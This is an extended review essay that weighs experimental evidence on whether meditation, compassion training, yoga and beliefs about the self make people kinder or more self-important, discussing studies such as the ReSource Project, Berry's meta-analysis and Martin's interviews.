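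The drug Persson and Savulescu propose would have to work in people with little concern for others, and extend that concern to strangers and foreigners while leaving people willing to resist injustice. The benefits would have to last for years, and other people would have to report being treated better by those who took it. Even then, a trial could not directly measure whether the drug made a catastrophe less likely. Citalopram has a particular weakness for this purpose. Someone who spends months preparing a biological weapon is using aggression as a means to an end, and Crockett and colleagues note that serotonin seems to matter less for this kind of aggression than for aggression in response to provocation.

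## Whether meditation training changes how people treat others

Meta-analyses have pooled trials of meditation and kindness, averaging their effects and giving more weight to the more precise trials. In one of the more sceptical, Kreplin and colleagues found 22 trials that randomly assigned healthy adults to meditation or a comparison group, 16 of which reported enough data to pool. On average, meditation increased prosocial feelings and behaviour by r = 0.26 (d of about 0.54), a medium effect. But the reviewers rated about three-fifths of the trials weak and none strong, and only one trial had checked whether the meditators expected to improve more than the comparison group.

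The average also combines different outcomes. Compassion and empathy rose, but Kreplin and colleagues found no reliable change in aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection to others. The rise in compassion is also less relevant to how people treat others, because most of those trials mainly used a questionnaire about self-compassion, or how kindly people treat themselves. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a later trial of app-based training, measured compassion for oneself and for others separately and found slightly larger gains for oneself (d = 0.30 to 0.44) than for others (d = 0.24 to 0.35).

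### Active control groups and waiting lists

In the trials Kreplin and colleagues reviewed, meditation had nearly the same average effect on compassion whether the comparison was an active control group (0.37) or a waiting list (0.36). Their abstract says that compassion increased only in the waiting-list trials, so a reader could easily draw the unsupported conclusion that the benefit disappears once researchers control for attention and expectation.

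The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, was −0.04 to 0.78 for the trials with active control groups and 0.20 to 0.79 for those with waiting lists. The first range just includes zero, so the result counts as non-significant. (The second is oddly lopsided around the estimate of 0.36 and may contain a misprint, though the journal does not seem to have published a correction.) When Kreplin and colleagues pooled all the outcomes, meditation had a significant effect compared with active control groups too.

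They also report that compassion rose only when one of the study's authors taught the meditation. The averages were 0.42 with an author as teacher and 0.26 without, but a direct test of the difference was not significant. An enthusiastic teacher may well produce better results, or may lead students to give the answers the teacher hopes for. There are too few trials to show that either happened.

Luberto, Shinday and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 26 trials with 1,714 people. Meditation improved both self-reports (0.40, on the same scale as d) and observed behaviour (0.45), and the benefit remained in comparisons with active control groups. The two teams searched the literature within a year of each other and probably included many of the same trials, so their results are not independent.

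The most recent of these meta-analyses, *Others in Mind* (2023), pooled 24 mindfulness trials that measured behaviour and found a smaller effect of 0.27, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.45. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the true average could be smaller still. The effect did not differ significantly between courses with and without ethical teaching.

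### Mindfulness without lessons in kindness

Participants in a course that talks about kindness can tell what the researchers hope to see. To avoid this problem in *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, Berry, Hoerr and colleagues left out every study that taught compassion or relied on self-reports. In the remaining 29 samples, with 3,100 people, mindfulness training increased prosocial behaviour, with an effect size of 0.43. The effect was no smaller against active control groups (0.46) than against people who did nothing (0.35), so attention from the researchers is unlikely to explain all of it.

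Mindfulness increased compassionate helping (effect size 0.55) but had almost no effect on generosity with money (0.03). In a typical test of helping, participants saw someone being left out of an online ball game. They then wrote that person an email and joined the game themselves, and the researchers scored how comforting the email was and how often participants threw the person the ball. Participants give up very little by helping in this way. Seven of the 13 samples in the helping category came from Berry's own group. In the six of these that used the ball game, effects ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, but when another team gave the same test to 158 people, the effect was 0.22.

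Schindler and Pfattheicher (2021), in *When it really counts*, object that this research seldom requires participants to give up anything. They asked 1,240 people in Germany and the United States how mindful they were in daily life, and gave them a chance to donate real money or share it with a stranger. Those who reported being more mindful were no more generous, and in the largest sample they gave somewhat less (r = −0.19). The study did not test the effects of training, but its findings agree with the near-zero result for generosity in the trials.

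That result fits poorly with the liberation view, which holds that people who grasp less should find it easier to give. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* considers whether mindfulness increases concern for others or just makes money less attractive. If money had lost its appeal, people in these experiments should have given more of it away. But most of them had meditated only once, for a few minutes, so the experiments barely test what years of practice do to craving.

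Longer courses should provide the best evidence, but there is little of it. Only eight of Berry and colleagues' 29 samples had more than one session. Their average effect was 0.41, but removing a single study made the result compatible with no effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and correcting for studies that appeared to be missing reduced the overall estimate from 0.43 to 0.32. Nobody had registered any of the studies in advance. Berry and colleagues estimate that only about 31 percent of the successful experiments would succeed again if repeated.

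The waiting-room studies are also small, although all of them found that meditators helped more. Berry and colleagues list four studies that tested whether participants would give up a seat, with fewer than 200 people in total. The study by Lim's group found by far the largest effect, at 1.16. The others found effects of 0.63 with 26 people, 0.27 with 35, and 0.49 with 75. The 75-person study used a sham form of mindfulness as its comparison and also gave participants a chance to help the experimenter. The original experiment behind the 26-person result included a separate group that learned compassion meditation, and both groups of meditators helped more than people on a waiting list.

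### The ReSource Project

Singer's group studied the components of meditation training separately in the ReSource Project. This was the nine-month German study in which Böckler and colleagues found that people's self-described kindness and their altruism did not rise together. Each of its three modules lasted three months, beginning with a three-day retreat and continuing with a weekly two-hour class and about half an hour of daily practice.

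The Presence module trained attention, mainly through focusing on the breath and scanning the body. The Affect module trained care and compassion. Its participants practised loving-kindness meditation and talked to a partner every day. They described something difficult and something they were grateful for while the partner listened without comment. The Perspective module trained people to understand their own and other people's thinking. In one exercise, a participant retold a recent event from the viewpoint of one part of their personality, such as their "inner clown", and a partner tried to guess which part it was.

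Two groups of about 80 people took all three modules, starting with Presence. One group then took Affect followed by Perspective, and the other took Perspective first. A third group of 81 took only Affect, and 90 people had no training. At the start and near the end of each module, the researchers measured altruism in several ways. Participants could share money with strangers, donate part of €50 to charity, or use up keys in a computer maze to clear another player's path. They believed the other players were real, but the researchers had scripted those players' moves.

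The small gain in altruistic behaviour (0.20 to 0.30) came after the Affect module, whether people took it first, second or third. Böckler and colleagues found no significant gain from training attention or perspective-taking. People in every group, including the untrained one, became less willing to pay to punish unfair players, probably because they were getting used to the games.

By contrast, people described themselves as more helpful and caring after every module, and the gains grew from 0.23 after three months to 0.64 after nine. Untrained people's self-descriptions did not change. So someone who completed all nine months would typically have felt considerably kinder, although six of those months had no reliable effect on altruistic behaviour. Böckler and colleagues suspect that some participants gave answers they thought desirable. Others may have sincerely mistaken feeling calmer,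 or understanding people better, for treating them better.

A significant result for compassion training and a non-significant result for attention training do not establish a difference between the two, which is the same problem as with the waiting lists. The main article compares each module with no training, and direct comparisons between modules are in a supplement. The researchers also matched the groups on age, income, personality and other traits instead of relying on chance alone, and they recruited the Affect-only group about a year after the other two.

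Still, this is better evidence than most. Only about 8 percent of participants dropped out, and people in all three modules had teachers, daily exercises and reasons to expect improvement. If those things alone made people more altruistic, the Presence and Perspective modules should have done so too.

The results also conflict less with Berry's than they seem to. Several ReSource measures involved giving away money, and Berry and colleagues found that mindfulness had no reliable effect on that either. Both findings fit the idea that training attention makes people quicker to comfort someone in front of them, but that making sacrifices for strangers takes practice in caring about them.

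### Helping victims and punishing offenders

Two weeks of compassion training may change what people do with their money. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* (Weng, Lapate and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 56 people listened to recordings for half an hour a day. Half practised compassion meditation, and the other half practised reappraisal, which means reinterpreting upsetting events so that they hurt less, for example by deciding that an argument with a partner had helped to resolve a conflict.

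Reappraisal is a good comparison because it also helps people manage their emotions, but for their own benefit. After training, participants watched one player give very little of a sum of money to another player who had none. They could then spend their own money to transfer some of the first player's money to the second. The people trained in compassion redistributed more than those trained in reappraisal.

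Redistribution both helps a victim and punishes an offender, so it cannot show whether people wanted to help or to punish. In the later experiment with separate games, Weng and colleagues found that compassion trainees gave more to the victim than the reappraisal group, who had learned to manage their own distress, but punished the offender no more or less. This is some evidence against the worry that kindness would weaken the sense of justice, as citalopram seemed to. The later experiment appears to have used the same trainees, so it clarifies the first result but does not replicate it.

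In an experiment that Weng and colleagues describe, people who had practised compassion meditation for years gave more to victims than other people did. They punished less than others when they were treated unfairly themselves, but about as much as others when someone else was treated unfairly. Long-term practitioners differ from other people in many ways besides meditating, so their training may not explain these results.

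### Compassion without shared distress

Exhaustion among nurses and others in caring jobs is often called "compassion fatigue". Singer considers the term a misnomer because she distinguishes compassion from empathic distress. On her account, sharing patients' distress exhausts these workers, and compassion would protect them.

The main evidence is the experiment by Klimecki, Singer and colleagues in which novices learned to share others' pain and then to respond with compassion. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* gives some reasons for caution. The 25 women in the training group had only a six-hour course in each skill, plus practice at home. The researchers did not randomly assign them to that group, and compared them with 28 women who learned memory techniques. How much the women in the training group practised was unrelated to how much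 they changed. Because they all trained in empathy first, the experiment also cannot show how compassion training would affect people who had not just had training that made them feel worse.

That experiment measured feelings and brain activity, but *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) tested helping. It used the maze game that ReSource later adopted, in which each player tries to reach a treasure worth half a Swiss franc before time runs out. Women helped the other player more after a day of compassion training, but not after memory training. This time, those who had practised more did show larger gains when the other player could not return the favour. That is some reason to think the training contributed, though keener women may have practised more and also been readier to help.

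People may be able to become less disturbed by suffering while paying closer attention to it, rather than by looking away. Weng, Lapate and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked at pictures of suffering. Among the compassion trainees, those who came to look more at the suffering showed a greater decline in the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and arousal. But only 12 compassion trainees had usable recordings, so the finding needs repeating with many more.

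### Guilt and making amends

Distress is sometimes useful, because people who feel guilty about hurting someone often try to put it right. Andrew Hafenbrack, who studies mindfulness at the University of Washington's business school, and his colleagues ran eight experiments with more than 1,400 people to test whether meditation interferes with this (*Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*, 2022).

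In one experiment, people wrote about either the previous day or something they felt guilty about, then listened to an eight-minute recording. Those told to focus on their breathing felt less guilty afterwards than those told to let their minds wander. The University of Washington describes two other experiments in which everyone wrote about wronging someone, then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. People who had meditated gave the person they had wronged about 17 percent less than those who had not, and the reduction in guilt accounted for the difference.

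The loss view predicts this result. The meditators felt less guilty about what they had done and became less willing to make up for it. But they made their choices moments after meditating, with imaginary money, and their guilt may have returned later that day. Someone less overwhelmed by guilt might also find it easier to face the person they hurt, and an experiment that ends after a few minutes would miss that.

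In the last experiment, Hafenbrack's team compared focused breathing with loving-kindness meditation. After loving-kindness meditation, people reported stronger intentions to contact the person they had wronged, apologise and make up, because they felt more love and were thinking more about others. Everyone in this experiment meditated, so it shows that loving-kindness is better than focused breathing for making amends, but not that it is as good as not meditating.

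Mindfulness may weaken guilt as well as anger. Berry and colleagues found that it reduced retaliation by 0.54 in tasks such as blasting an opponent with noise or deciding how much hot sauce someone had to eat. If a few minutes of attending to the breath calm both emotions, meditators would retaliate less against people who had provoked them, but would also do less to make amends to people they had wronged. An average over all prosocial behaviour would hide these opposing effects.

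### Independent and interdependent people

The effects of mindfulness may also depend on self-construal, or how people think of themselves. People with an independent self-construal see themselves mainly as separate individuals, while people with an interdependent one see themselves mainly in terms of relationships and groups. *Minding Your Own Business?* reports two experiments on this. In the first, with 366 adults, a short mindfulness exercise, compared with a control exercise, made relatively independent people less helpful and relatively interdependent people more helpful.

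Independent people might have differed from the others in some other way that explained the result. In the second experiment, with 325 people, the researchers therefore prompted participants to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent before the exercise. Mindfulness again lowered helping among those prompted to see themselves as independent and raised it among those prompted to see themselves as interdependent. This is some of the best experimental support for the amplifier view, though it concerns how people see themselves and not their values as such.

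Researchers cannot always reproduce the results of other teams' priming experiments. Kreplin and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which reminding people of old age seemed to make them walk more slowly. A later team found this effect only when it led the experimenters to expect slower walking.

*Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior* (Poulin, Ministero and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, offers only modest support for the earlier experiments. The researchers gave 149 people a chance to stuff envelopes for a charity. More mindful people stuffed more envelopes, but only if they identified strongly with groups or scored low on individualism. The study does not replicate the earlier experiments, because nobody received training and the researchers had not registered it in advance.

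Other differences between people may matter. Berry and colleagues describe an experiment in which mindfulness alone did not raise donations overall, but did among people who were already empathetic. *The Moderating Role of Personality* (Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander, 2025) reports that people prone to anxiety and low mood became more prosocial when their course added exercises based on Buddhist ethics and wisdom. Researchers who test enough traits will find some that seem to matter by chance, so they should name the trait before starting the next study.

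### Designing a decisive trial

The ReSource results suggest that a realistic effect to look for is a d of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers need about 400 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in how training affects two kinds of people would take about four times as many. No trial described here was nearly that large.

Four groups would be enough to separate the main explanations. One would practise loving-kindness and compassion, another would practise only attention to the breath, a third would get a convincing sham, and the fourth would go on a waiting list. Kreplin and colleagues describe a sham designed by a researcher named Smith, who wrote a 71-page manual for a meditation technique he had made up. An assistant who did not know it was a placebo lectured on its merits, and participants then sat in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day, thinking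 about whatever they liked. Ashar and colleagues' study of 57 people included one group that took a pretend hormone and another that only became more familiar with people who were suffering, since familiarity alone might increase concern.

In a good trial of meditation training, different people would do the teaching and the research, and all participants would say beforehand how much they expected to change. The training would last at least three months, with a follow-up a year later. The researchers would register one main outcome in advance, which should be a behaviour that requires participants to give up time or money when they do not think anyone is assessing them. The researchers should also record whether participants apologise to people they have really hurt and put things right, and ask families whether the participants have become more or less attentive. The families would usually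 know who had been meditating, but they would have less reason than the meditators to exaggerate any improvement.

The case for compassion training would be strong if the compassion group did more for strangers than the sham group did, and treated their families and the people they had wronged at least as well as before. If the breathing group became calmer and apologised less, teachers would have good reason to stop offering attention training on its own.

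## Whether spiritual practice shrinks self-importance or feeds it

In the ReSource Project, participants described themselves as kinder after every kind of training, including the two kinds that had no reliable effect on their altruism. Perhaps they had spent months trying to become better people and had come to believe they were succeeding. That would be a problem for the liberation view, which holds that practice reduces self-concern.

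Psychologists have tested two opposing predictions about yoga and meditation. The first is that they "quiet the ego", so that people attach less importance to their own qualities and judge them more accurately. The second is that they increase self-enhancement, the tendency to overrate oneself. This prediction follows from the self-centrality principle, which holds that practising a skill makes it more important to a person's sense of who they are, and that people overrate themselves at whatever is important to them. Scientific American's *The Science of Spiritual Narcissism* traces the principle to the nineteenth-century psychologist William James. If it is right, a pianist who practises every day will come to think she plays better than she does, and someone who works on being humble will become proud of their humility.

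### Yoga students and meditators in Germany

In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks. The yoga students filled in the same questionnaire after some of their classes and at other times when they had done no yoga for at least 24 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*. The meditators answered either before or after a guided loving-kindness meditation. Because the researchers compared people with themselves, the results cannot be due to vain people being more likely to take up yoga.

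The study's online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*, lists the questions. The yoga students compared their skill at holding postures and concentrating with that of the average student in their class. The meditators rated how loving, helpful and "free from egotism" they were compared with the average participant. Both groups also answered questions about self-esteem and communal narcissism, an inflated belief in one's own goodness and good influence. One item was "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding".

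The table gives the average rise in scores after practice, in units of their typical spread, so the numbers can be read much like d. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Measure | After yoga | After meditation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above average | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Communal narcissism | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.32) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
| Self-esteem | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.44) | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.14) |

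People thought slightly better of themselves after practising, the opposite of the ego-quieting prediction. But the effects are small, especially for meditation, and the rise in the meditators' communal narcissism could easily be due to chance. The supplement nevertheless calls that result "substantial" evidence for the self-centrality principle, based on odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a rise over a fall. Those odds leave out the possibility that little or nothing changed.

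Most of these people overrated themselves even before they practised. On a scale where 41 meant average, the meditators rated their own character at 51 when they had not just meditated. Accurate ratings should have averaged about 41.

Yoga did not make people more self-important in every way. It had no effect on their agreement with statements such as "I like having authority over people". Gebauer and colleagues had predicted this, since they expected self-enhancement to rise only for qualities that yoga students value. The result is fairly reassuring for other people, because a yoga student who thinks she is unusually caring is probably easier to live with than one who wants to be in charge.

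Two further measures in the meditation experiment compared what people claimed with the facts. In one, participants rated their familiarity with several forms of meditation and aid organisations, some of which the researchers had invented. In the other, they judged the emotions in photographs and then rated their own accuracy. Meditation had no significant effect on either kind of overclaiming. Gebauer and colleagues give little weight to these results because the measures were new and not very reliable. Also, someone who knows vipassanā, a real Buddhist practice, could easily misread one of the invented names, "vipannana meditation". Still, the clearest evidence of self-enhancement comes from self-ratings that were not checked against the facts.

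Years of experience made no significant difference to the effect, so beginners do not seem to explain it. But this comparison only measures the change from a single session, not whether someone who has practised for twenty years has become more or less self-important since starting. Each session could briefly raise self-importance even as it slowly declined over the years, just as exercise raises the heart rate for an hour but lowers the resting heart rate in the long run.

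### The Canadian replications

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, preregistered and repeated both experiments in Canada, with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in a meditation programme. Self-enhancement rose again, so the German result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

The evidence for the explanation was weaker. If the self-centrality principle is right, practice should first make yoga or kindness more important to people's sense of themselves, and self-enhancement should follow. The Canadian team did not clearly find that first change in either experiment. They found some evidence that differences in the measures and samples were responsible, and when they combined their data with the German data, the results supported all the original conclusions. But the combined data include the results they were trying to check, so this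 is weaker support than a successful replication in the new data alone would have been. FORRT's *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

People seem to rate themselves a little higher just after practising, but the reason is less certain. They may simply be in a better mood.

### What counts as a quiet ego

Lumma, Heidenreich and Michalak (2019), in *How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?*, question whether the German experiments measured a quiet ego. Loy, Clemens and Reese (2022), in *Mind–Body Practice Is Related to Pro-environmental Engagement*, explain the objection in detail. Wayment, Collier and colleagues (2015), in *Brief quiet ego contemplation reduces oxidative stress and mind-wandering*, describe a quiet ego as a combination of detached awareness, an inclusive identity, taking other people's perspectives,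 and personal growth. Psychologists who study the quiet ego do not equate it with a low opinion of oneself, so someone with a quiet ego could well agree with the self-esteem item "I take a positive attitude toward myself".

Lumma and colleagues' objection is surely right about self-esteem. Loving-kindness meditation usually includes wishing oneself well, so people who like themselves more afterwards have done what the instructions asked. The objection also applies to self-centrality. In the meditation experiment, the researchers measured it by asking people how central it was to them to be loving, helpful and free from greed, and anyone who hopes that meditation makes people kinder should want those ratings to rise.

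Lumma and colleagues also suggest that people who agree with "I will be well known for the good deeds I will have done" may be thinking more of the deeds than the fame. This explanation is less convincing, and it does not work for "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding". It also does not explain why people would rate themselves freer from egotism than the average participant after about 15 minutes of wishing others well. A person with an inclusive identity and a good grasp of other people's perspectives should be slow to make that comparison.

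Because the participants answered the same questions several times, they may also have guessed that the researchers expected higher scores after practice. Loy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 211 people who did yoga or meditation with 190 who did neither. On average, the practitioners had been doing yoga for about seven years or meditating for about nine. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem, and the only part of communal narcissism on which practitioners scored higher was expecting to have a good influence on the world. Practitioners also reported more self-compassion and identified more strongly with all of humanity.

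Loy and colleagues conclude that practice may quiet the ego after all, but their study can't show what caused the differences. People who already identified with humanity may have been more likely to take up meditation, and men made up 19 percent of the practitioners and 39 percent of the others. A study with groups of this size would also miss a difference of 0.2 in self-esteem about half the time. The finding on self-compassion has better support. *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, a review of mindfulness programmes, cites two meta-analyses in which self-compassion rose more in participants than in people who had no training. Self-compassion is weak evidence, though, of how people treat others.

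### Feeling spiritually superior

The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk became interested in spiritual vanity when her boyfriend came back from a week's retreat with insights he felt he could not explain to her. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she describes how she and Anouk Visser later developed a scale of spiritual superiority. One of its six items is "I am more aware of what is between heaven and earth than most people". Another is about whether the world would improve if everyone else shared the respondent's insights.

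Vonk and Visser gave the scale to participants in three studies (about 3,700 people, according to The Spectator). For the first study, they recruited students from mindfulness schools and from "energetic" training centres, which teach skills such as reading auras and revisiting past lives. For the other two, they recruited readers of a popular psychology magazine. They also included people with no spiritual training.

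In all three studies, people with energetic training scored highest on spiritual superiority. They also rated themselves above the mindfulness students at being in touch with their senses and bodies, which is what mindfulness schools teach. Vonk infers that this advantage is illusory. She is probably right, although the studies did not test how well anyone could sense their own body. People who scored high on spiritual superiority also tended to score high on communal narcissism and to believe they had psychic abilities, such as influencing the world with their thoughts.

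Feedback may be one reason the schools differ. A chess player who overrates himself will lose games, but a man who believes he can see auras may never find out that he can't. Vonk adds that mindfulness teachers usually warn their students about the ego. If those warnings work, whether a practice feeds self-importance may depend on what people learn alongside it.

However, these are correlations, and Vonk herself says the training may not have caused the feeling of superiority. People who already think they have special powers have an obvious reason to enrol in a school for them. The magazine readers had also chosen their own training. Scientific American suggests that some courses attract narcissistic people and then give them new reasons to feel special, which would be a case of the amplifier view. To test this, researchers would have to measure people before they enrol and compare them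 with similar people who were turned away or put on a waiting list.

Another weakness of the scale is that it counts agreement with an item as superiority, whether that agreement reflects vanity or an accurate judgement. After two years of training in body awareness, for example, a person who says she is more in touch with her body than most people may really be so.

### Spiritual bypassing

A person can also misuse spiritual practice without feeling superior to anyone. John Welwood, an American psychotherapist and Buddhist practitioner, introduced the term "spiritual bypassing" in the 1980s for the use of spiritual ideas and practices to avoid unresolved feelings, and sometimes ordinary responsibilities such as earning a living or keeping a marriage going. He had noticed this in Buddhist communities and in himself. He thought people who did it were trying to rise above their problems before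 they had faced them.

Welwood argued that being free of attachment is different from avoiding it. Someone who learned as a child not to rely on other people may like Buddhist teaching about non-attachment because it seems to approve of keeping them at a distance. Defenders of the loss view would say that such a person's care for others has weakened, but Welwood's account is that the person was already afraid of closeness and found in practice a respectable reason to avoid it.

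Suppose a man fell out with his father years ago and then took up meditation. When his sister asks him to help look after their father, who is now frail, he calmly tells her that he has let go of the past and that everyone has their own path. But if he had let go of the quarrel, he could presumably spend an afternoon with his father. If he finds a reason not to go each time she asks, leaving her to do all the work, he has probably avoided his anger rather than lost it.

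Researchers have tried to measure spiritual bypassing with questionnaires. The best known is the Spiritual Bypass Scale, which Fox, Cashwell and Picciotto published in 2017. Some of its 13 items are about avoiding psychological problems, and others are about explaining life's difficulties in spiritual terms. The method is limited because people who are avoiding a feeling are badly placed to report it. It also risks treating sincere religious belief as a symptom, since a woman who trusts that God will help her through a divorce may also be seeing a lawyer and crying to her friends.

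The concept is also hard to prove wrong. If the man says he is angry with his father, a critic can point to unfinished business, and if he says he feels at peace, the critic can say he is suppressing his anger. To make the claim testable, the critic would have to say in advance what would count against it. For instance, if the man is bypassing, he should become tense when he has to talk about his father in detail and keep avoiding him even when a visit would be easy. If he visits every week and is relaxed there, the critic should accept that he was at peace.

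### Watching what people do over years

None of these studies observed how participants treated other people. This matters because self-importance and helpfulness can go together. Loy and colleagues cite research by Naderi suggesting that communal narcissists behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but only when other people can see them or when it involves no sacrifice. A meditator who becomes proud of being kind might therefore become more helpful at a public fundraiser but not at home.

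Researchers could follow people for several years and record whether they do chores that nobody notices, admit mistakes, and keep visiting a difficult relative. They could also record how people respond to criticism from someone of lower status, which should be easier to bear for a person who has become less self-important. They should not rely on reports from a person's own students, since some revered teachers abused followers who believed their teacher had no ego left.

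The results might favour neither prediction. Practitioners could become both kinder and slightly vainer about their kindness, as a pianist who overrates her playing may still improve by practising. That would count against the claim that people become compassionate by losing their self-concern, but the practitioners' families and colleagues would still be better off.

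## Whether a lasting loss of the sense of self changes what people care about

*I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) quotes a woman who realised during walking meditation that nobody was doing the walking. A moment later she was proud of having realised it. Other people say that their sense of being a self faded years ago and has not come back. Many of them call this awakening or enlightenment. It differs from believing that the self is unreal, a belief people can acquire by reading. If self-concern is what limits compassion, people who have lost their sense of self should be unusually compassionate.

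### Monks and nuns who deny the self

Śāntideva thought people who understand there is no self have no reason to put themselves first. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who believe there is no self are less afraid of death and more generous. They compared Tibetan monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans. About 500 to 1,600 people answered each set of questions.

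Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated how strongly they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life, and how much the destruction of the self at death frightened them. Some also imagined that they had an illness that would kill them in six months, and that one dose of a medicine would give them six more. They could keep the dose or give it to a stranger with the same illness. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger gaining anywhere from a month or less to more than five years of life.

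| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Kept the medicine every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 79 | 5.5 | 3.1 (Christian), 3.3 (non-religious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (non-religious) |
| Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Bhutanese | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | not asked |
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |

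Ninety-five percent of the monks and nuns said the absence of a lasting self was a reason not to fear death. Yet they feared the destruction of the self far more than anyone else did, and most would not give up six months of their own lives to give a stranger more than five years. Thirty senior Tibetan scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, put the ideal level of this fear at 2.2.

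The monks and nuns feared the self's destruction more than any other group did, but their total scores on the questionnaire, which also covered fears such as the effect on their families, were similar to those of most other groups. The abstract's statement that they feared death more than any other group is therefore true only of that one fear. Nobody asked lay Buddhists the medicine question, so the study cannot show whether the monks' and nuns' choices were related to their training or to Tibetan culture more generally.

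Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monks and nuns were more honest than the other groups. If so, the Hindus and Americans would all have exaggerated their generosity, and there is no particular reason to think they did. The monks and nuns may instead have believed that they would do more good with six months than a random stranger would. That would make their choices less selfish, but it would not explain their fear.

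Nichols and colleagues prefer the explanation that remembering an event makes people feel that it happened to them, whatever they believe about selves. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief. The monks and nuns may therefore feel that they are the same person throughout this life but believe that nothing of that person will survive it. They believed in life after death as firmly as the other groups did, but that belief is compatible with thinking that whoever is reborn will be someone else.

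None of the participants was a long-term meditator, and Nichols and colleagues do not report how many hours each had practised. The results are therefore compatible with the explanation Garfield and colleagues took from Tsongkhapa, that only years of meditation remove innate self-centredness. The study is good evidence that denying the self does not reliably make people generous, but we can learn little from it about people who have stopped experiencing a self.

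### Martin's interviews

Martin (2020), in *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, interviewed 319 people who said they had undergone a lasting loss of the sense of self. He called this state "persistent non-symbolic experience", largely because participants would accept the name. He found the first participants through books and public documents and asked them to suggest others. All had been in the state for at least a year and belonged to a community that took their claims seriously. Most interviews lasted 6 to 12 hours. About 14 percent of participants had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer.

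Martin arranged the reports along a continuum of "locations", and about 95 percent of participants were at one of the first four. At Location 1, people felt that their self had expanded and that everything was fundamentally all right. They still had bad moods, but these passed quickly. At Location 2, they no longer felt that there was someone inside doing the seeing and hearing. At Location 3, they felt a single, nearly constant emotion, a mixture of joy, love and impersonal or divine compassion. At Location 4, people no longer had that emotion, thoughts about themselves or any sense of making decisions.

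Location 3 is close to what the liberation view predicts, and Location 4 sounds more like what defenders of the loss view fear. But people who had moved to Location 4 said they felt better than before. A few moved beyond Location 4, and some of them said love had come back, but when Martin asked what it was like, their answers often sounded nothing like love as most people know it.

People at Location 4 had no sense of agency but still got things done. They included a doctoral student, a young professor and an executive who sat on several boards. Their desires may have changed more than their work. One man said that his eyes sometimes turned towards women sunbathing on a campus lawn, but that nothing further happened in him. He may have been right, but the cocaine experiment showed that people do not always notice what they want.

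Participants generally kept their hobbies, tastes and politics. Those who were environmentalists remained so, and the others usually didn't take up the cause. Some expected to have to explain themselves at work and were puzzled when nobody noticed a change. Families usually noticed little either, except when someone who had been depressed cheered up. This is a problem for the liberation view, because families should have noticed a large increase in compassion, though they should also have noticed if participants had stopped caring.

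However, this evidence is mostly what participants said about other people's reactions. In one case, Martin compared a participant's account of himself with his girlfriend's. The participant, a retired doctor at Location 2 whose father and sister had died within a week, told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. His girlfriend, questioned separately by a colleague of Martin's, said that he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite and was much tenser than usual. Martin found the same mismatch in two other participants under stress. If a doctor can miss these signs in himself, he could also be wrong about how much attention he pays to his girlfriend.

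Martin also found that some participants left situations that disturbed their inner peace, which in some cases meant getting divorced. Those further along the continuum often forgot appointments, although they remembered routines such as collecting a child from school. Defenders of the loss view would expect such lapses, but these people may have cared as much as ever and had worse memories. Many kept lists around the house to remind themselves.

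Almost all participants preferred their current location to any earlier one. Some who had moved to a later location and then returned preferred the earlier one again, and could explain why they had once argued for the later one. Their approval, like that of the woman on retreat, seems to depend on the state they are in at the time. People who have lost the state altogether could compare it with ordinary life. Martin came across 17 of them, nine of whom had lost it during extreme stress, but he did not interview them in full.

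### Meditators who had difficulties

For *The varieties of contemplative experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists who could describe meditation experiences that were difficult or had changed them significantly. Most were meditation teachers, and 43 percent had practised for more than 10,000 hours. Because the researchers selected people who had had such experiences, the study's percentages do not show how common these effects are among meditators in general.

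Three-quarters had felt bliss or other positive emotions. Motives or goals had changed in 78 percent, 18 percent had lost pleasure or drive, and 17 percent had become emotionally flat or detached. About a third reported changes in empathy or in their feelings towards others, often feeling other people's emotions more strongly. Half had trouble in their social lives, while 7 percent became more sociable.

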